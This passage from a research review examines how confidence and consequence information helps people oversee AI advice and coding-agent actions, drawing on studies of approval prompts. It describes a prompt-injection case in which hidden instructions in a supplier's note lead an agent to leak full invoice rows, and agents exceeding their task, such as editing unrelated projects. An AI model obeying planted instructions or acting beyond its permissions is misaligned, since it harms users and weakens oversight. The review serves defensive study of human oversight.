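Five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, but the other four went from no alerts to a short list, so the 12% combines the effects of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones. The study also measured exposure to risky drug combinations, not injury. Bakker (2023) reports in *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* that patients were also better monitored and spent less time in intensive care.

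The Baltimore hospital used the supplier's generic levels to choose which alerts to keep, whereas the Dutch researchers asked which interactions matter in intensive care, where staff monitor patients continuously. Of the interactions assessed, 40% were not relevant there. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes primary care practices that had also screened out unimportant alerts. Their clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 remaining alerts, far above the rates in Baltimore, although the study had no comparison group. Reviewers considered 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate, so many of the alerts kept after screening still weren't useful.

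Better severity grading therefore seems to help when it reflects the setting people work in, but it doesn't guarantee that they will heed the top-level warnings. Clinicians in Edrees's study overrode 87.3% of alerts about a very short list of extremely dangerous drug combinations. Drug alerts mostly lack an estimate of how likely the harm is for the particular patient. The teaching hospital's software produced false alarms partly because it didn't account for patients' QTc values, a heart measurement that helps show who is at risk of a dangerous rhythm.

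A calibrated confidence score could fill a similar gap for an AI tool, at least for parts such as the door latch, where only a low score calls for a warning. The brackets would set off a warning nearly every time, so the factory would do better to inspect them routinely and warn only when one is about to go into service uninspected.

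## Consequence information in engineering design and software work

An AI tool can also advise whoever chooses a bracket's design before the factory prints it. A design error affects every copy and may go unnoticed until one fails. By contrast, developers who work with AI coding agents may approve dozens of actions a day and can undo many of them in seconds.

None of the studies below compared a confidence score alone with the same score plus a consequence indicator. The closest study tested a statement of consequences without a confidence score.

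### Choosing between engine brackets

In *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) report two experiments in which 90 people chose between pairs of designs for a 3D-printed jet-engine bracket. All had taken at least one university course in structural mechanics, but 82 were students and five said they were working professionals.

The 33 people in the first experiment compared brackets by their mass and how far they would bend under load. The 57 in the second also had to consider manufacturing time. Each participant judged 30 pairs of brackets, using 3D models, a simulation of how each bracket would deform under the worst load, and graphs of the criteria. They also saw which design an AI model suggested, with a warning that it might be wrong.

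The researchers simulated the AI by ranking 381 real designs. When one design in a pair was better, the AI suggested it 71% of the time. When the two designs ranked equally, the suggestion was arbitrary. About half of the people in the second experiment also saw, as an explanation, a similar design that the AI would have suggested. The table shows the median for each group.

| | Two criteria | Three criteria | Three criteria and an example |
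|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested design when one was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Followed right suggestions | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Rejected wrong suggestions | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Chose the better design | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Followed arbitrary suggestions | 78% | 45% | 44% |

Someone who always picked the better design would have chosen the suggested one 71% of the time. Participants chose it less often, mainly because they turned down good suggestions, and Nandy and colleagues conclude that participants underused the AI. But the median participant did slightly better than someone who accepted every suggestion would have. Nobody worked without suggestions, so the experiments can't show whether the AI helped.

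The examples had no measurable effect. People who saw an example rejected 83% of wrong suggestions, compared with 67% for those who didn't, but each person saw only about six wrong suggestions, so the difference is about one answer per person.

With two criteria, participants seem to have used the AI to break ties between equally ranked designs. A confidence score could have shown them that the AI's output did not clearly favor any of the designs. But participants saw neither a confidence score nor the consequences of a wrong choice, so the experiments did not test the effect of showing either.

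Some participants seem to have worked out the consequences for themselves. The AI gave every criterion equal weight, but people who thought about the bracket's use on an aircraft often put strength first. In the second experiment, participants often rejected a suggested design that was lighter and quicker to make but bent more, and the researchers counted this as a mistake. Rejecting it may have been sensible, because a bracket that is a little too heavy wastes fuel, while one that bends too far could damage an engine. If the researchers had stated how serious each kind of error would be, they could have distinguished reasonable caution from a failure to use good advice.

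### What a load simulation leaves out

The simulations in these experiments showed how each bracket would deform, whether or not the AI's suggestion was right. In practice, an AI model may produce the simulation too. Surrogate models, including commercial ones such as Ansys SimAI and Altair PhysicsAI, learn from earlier simulations and predict the result of a new one much faster than running it. A stress plot from a surrogate model could itself be wrong, so the engineer also needs to know what would follow from an error in it.

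For a predicted number, the size of the error matters as well as its probability. Suppose a surrogate model predicts a peak stress of 150 megapascals in one bracket and 230 in another, and the metal in both bends permanently at 250. The first bracket would bend permanently if the true stress were 67% higher than predicted, but the second would do so if it were only 9% higher. If the model's predictions are usually within 10% of the true value, the engineer can reasonably accept the first and should run a full simulation of the second. Labeling both predictions "high confidence" would hide this difference.

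A more useful display for the second bracket might read "Predicted stress: 230. Usual error: up to 10%. Bends permanently at 250. If it bends: motor may fall." The last sentence has to come from outside the surrogate model, because the model's inputs are the bracket's shape and load and don't include what is underneath the motor. Nandy and colleagues point out that engineers often can't resolve their doubts about a design until after expensive tests or actual use, so the best time to show the display is before the factory starts production.

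### What developers consider before approving an action

A coding agent writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it may ask permission before running a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production systems show only the raw command on a single line. The developer has to work out what the command will do.

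The text of a command may not reveal its consequences, so the Caper system of Wu and colleagues first runs the command in isolation. Of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that told the user too little, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions described how they react to different kinds of request.

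| Request | Reaction | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Action in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with a clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
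| Full administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Another 23.4% would never let an agent delete files. Respondents also said they checked some requests more carefully, including requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges (76.6%) and unexpected requests (63.6%).

The evidence on reversibility comes from the interviews. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something, prefers to do any justified deletion by hand, and keeps backups and a version history to undo mistakes. Salerno and colleagues propose, but did not test, prompts that show whether and how an action can be reversed, with stronger warnings when it can't.

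The interviews also show that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do too much. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. A prompt that named the workspace but not the affected projects would not have shown this.

These answers are self-reported, and the same survey suggests that people often do less than they say. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver work said they wouldn't read anything.

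Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers therefore seem to take more care with sensitive actions, but the difference is modest.

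The 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did. They may have had better safeguards elsewhere, such as isolated test systems, and the survey can't show cause and effect. But a developer can know that a project is dangerous without knowing which commands could cause harm. This is a reason to describe the consequences of each action rather than remind people that their work is important.

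Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that developers can see what has changed when they review code, but have to predict an action's effects when they approve it.

In a survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to skip close review before approving certain actions, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Seeing the changes may have helped them, or they may just be more careful people. The survey therefore doesn't show whether previewing an action's effects would improve decisions.

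### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes these high rates as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

They may be doing so, but, as with overrides of drug alerts, the rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose three of every 100 requests should be refused. A developer who checks every request perfectly will approve 97%, but so will one who refuses three at random and lets through almost all of the bad ones. Anthropic says that most of the requests were probably for safe commands.

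Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a reasonable plan because she prefers another approach.

Planting a request that people should refuse is a much better test for inattention than measuring the approval rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

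The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the result to support a change to its product, which now has another AI model check actions by default instead of asking the user about each one. That automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The experiment used an ordinary prompt without confidence or consequence information, so it shows the problem but doesn't test whether a consequence indicator would solve it.

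### Spelling out the consequences of an action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that does state the consequences. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, which looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient.

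Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The most detailed kind repeated the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not state whether this broke the rules. Another group saw the same facts as a chronological log. The table includes d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, which this report calculates from the study's counts.

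| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

The groups with more information were more cautious, but also better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence, rather than leaving people to work it out from the log, is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a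 chain of several steps; both groups approved seven of 30 unsafe requests of this kind.

Unsafe requests are probably much rarer at work. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the rates in the table held, adding the statement to the facts in the log would help people catch about eight more unsafe requests per 10,000 requests, but they would also refuse about 165 more legitimate ones, or roughly 20 for each extra unsafe request caught. Those refusals would be worth accepting for requests that could leak customer records, but not for those that could only misplace a draft.

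Participants never saw how likely the agent was to have made a mistake, so the experiment tested consequence information alone.

### Rules that people write in advance

If developers can't read every prompt properly, they could decide in advance which consequences they will accept. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

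One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model referred to it. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Decided on every action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
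| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules rarely determined whether an action went ahead. People in this group approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

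It's unclear why they approved so many. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who did answer those prompts were a more permissive group. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, though all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

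Overreach isn't always harmful. Examples included calling the airport to confirm a flight and adding $12 of travel insurance, which some people might have wanted. No real money or data was at stake. Letting the agent read private messages is harder to excuse. In the group with rules, 17 of the 23 people asked for this permission gave it, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided on every action.

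The result isn't evidence against showing consequences, because all three groups saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount, recipient or data involved. The groups differed in when and how they made decisions, and none saw a confidence score. The experiment suggests that a rule should settle a decision whenever it can. "Never" would have blocked all the overreach involving private information without stopping any necessary action, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". At the factory, such a rule could be to inspect every bracket routinely, whereas "ask about brackets" would leave the engineer with the same prompts as before.

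### Where a consequence indicator should help most

The value of a consequence indicator depends on the setting. The table compares the bracket designer's choice with two kinds of action by a coding agent. The entries describe typical cases, and some software projects will be exceptions.

| | Choosing a bracket design | Agent edits project files | Agent changes a live system or sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
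| When an error shows | Often only after expensive tests or in use | Often at the next test or code review | At once, or never if nobody notices a leak |
| Whether someone can undo it | Easily before production, with difficulty afterwards | Usually, by restoring an earlier version | Often not |
| Who is accountable | The engineer and company that release the design | The developer who accepts the code | The developer who approves the action, although customers may bear the loss |
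| How often people decide | A few decisions, each of which may take hours | Many times an hour if the agent asks about each edit | Usually less often |

Each prompt takes time to read, and Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes, and 100 prompts with the full consequence statement would take about 55 minutes. A developer is unlikely to spend nearly an hour a day on this, and Anthropic's testers caught less as the number of prompts grew.

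Suppose a developer's time costs $100 an hour, one request in 1,000 is unsafe and each needless refusal wastes a minute. By a rough calculation, the full prompt then costs about 47 cents more per request than the short one in reading time and 10 cents more in needless refusals. If it cuts approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%, as in the experiment, it saves money overall when an unsafe action would cost more than about $1,800. The true threshold may be higher, because people who rarely see an unsafe request are likely to be less attentive.

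Few edits to files with a version history would cost $1,800 to fix, so they usually don't need a prompt. Anthropic's automated mode already lets the agent make such edits without a separate check, because developers can review them later. Deleting a customer database that has no backup could cost far more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a consequence indicator seems most worthwhile in prompts for those changes.

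Accountability may make people more cautious, but it doesn't show them what a command will do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers who would give AI less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome. In their own survey, 46% of respondents worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. A developer in that position needs a clear description of an action's effects before she approves it. If the loss would fall on customers or another team, the description should include that, because she may otherwise think only of her own project.

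An indicator also helps more when it shows people something they don't already know. Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The developer can judge better what she agreed to, because she knows what she meant when she asked the agent to "clean up old branches". But she may not know that the command will delete her colleagues' copies as well as her own, and a consequence indicator can show her that.

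By contrast, many of the people choosing engine brackets could see for themselves why bending mattered on an aircraft, but nothing on the screen showed how likely a suggestion was to be wrong. A calibrated confidence score might have helped them more than a warning about engine damage. A consequence indicator would be more useful to a designer of general-purpose brackets, who doesn't know what customers will hang from them.
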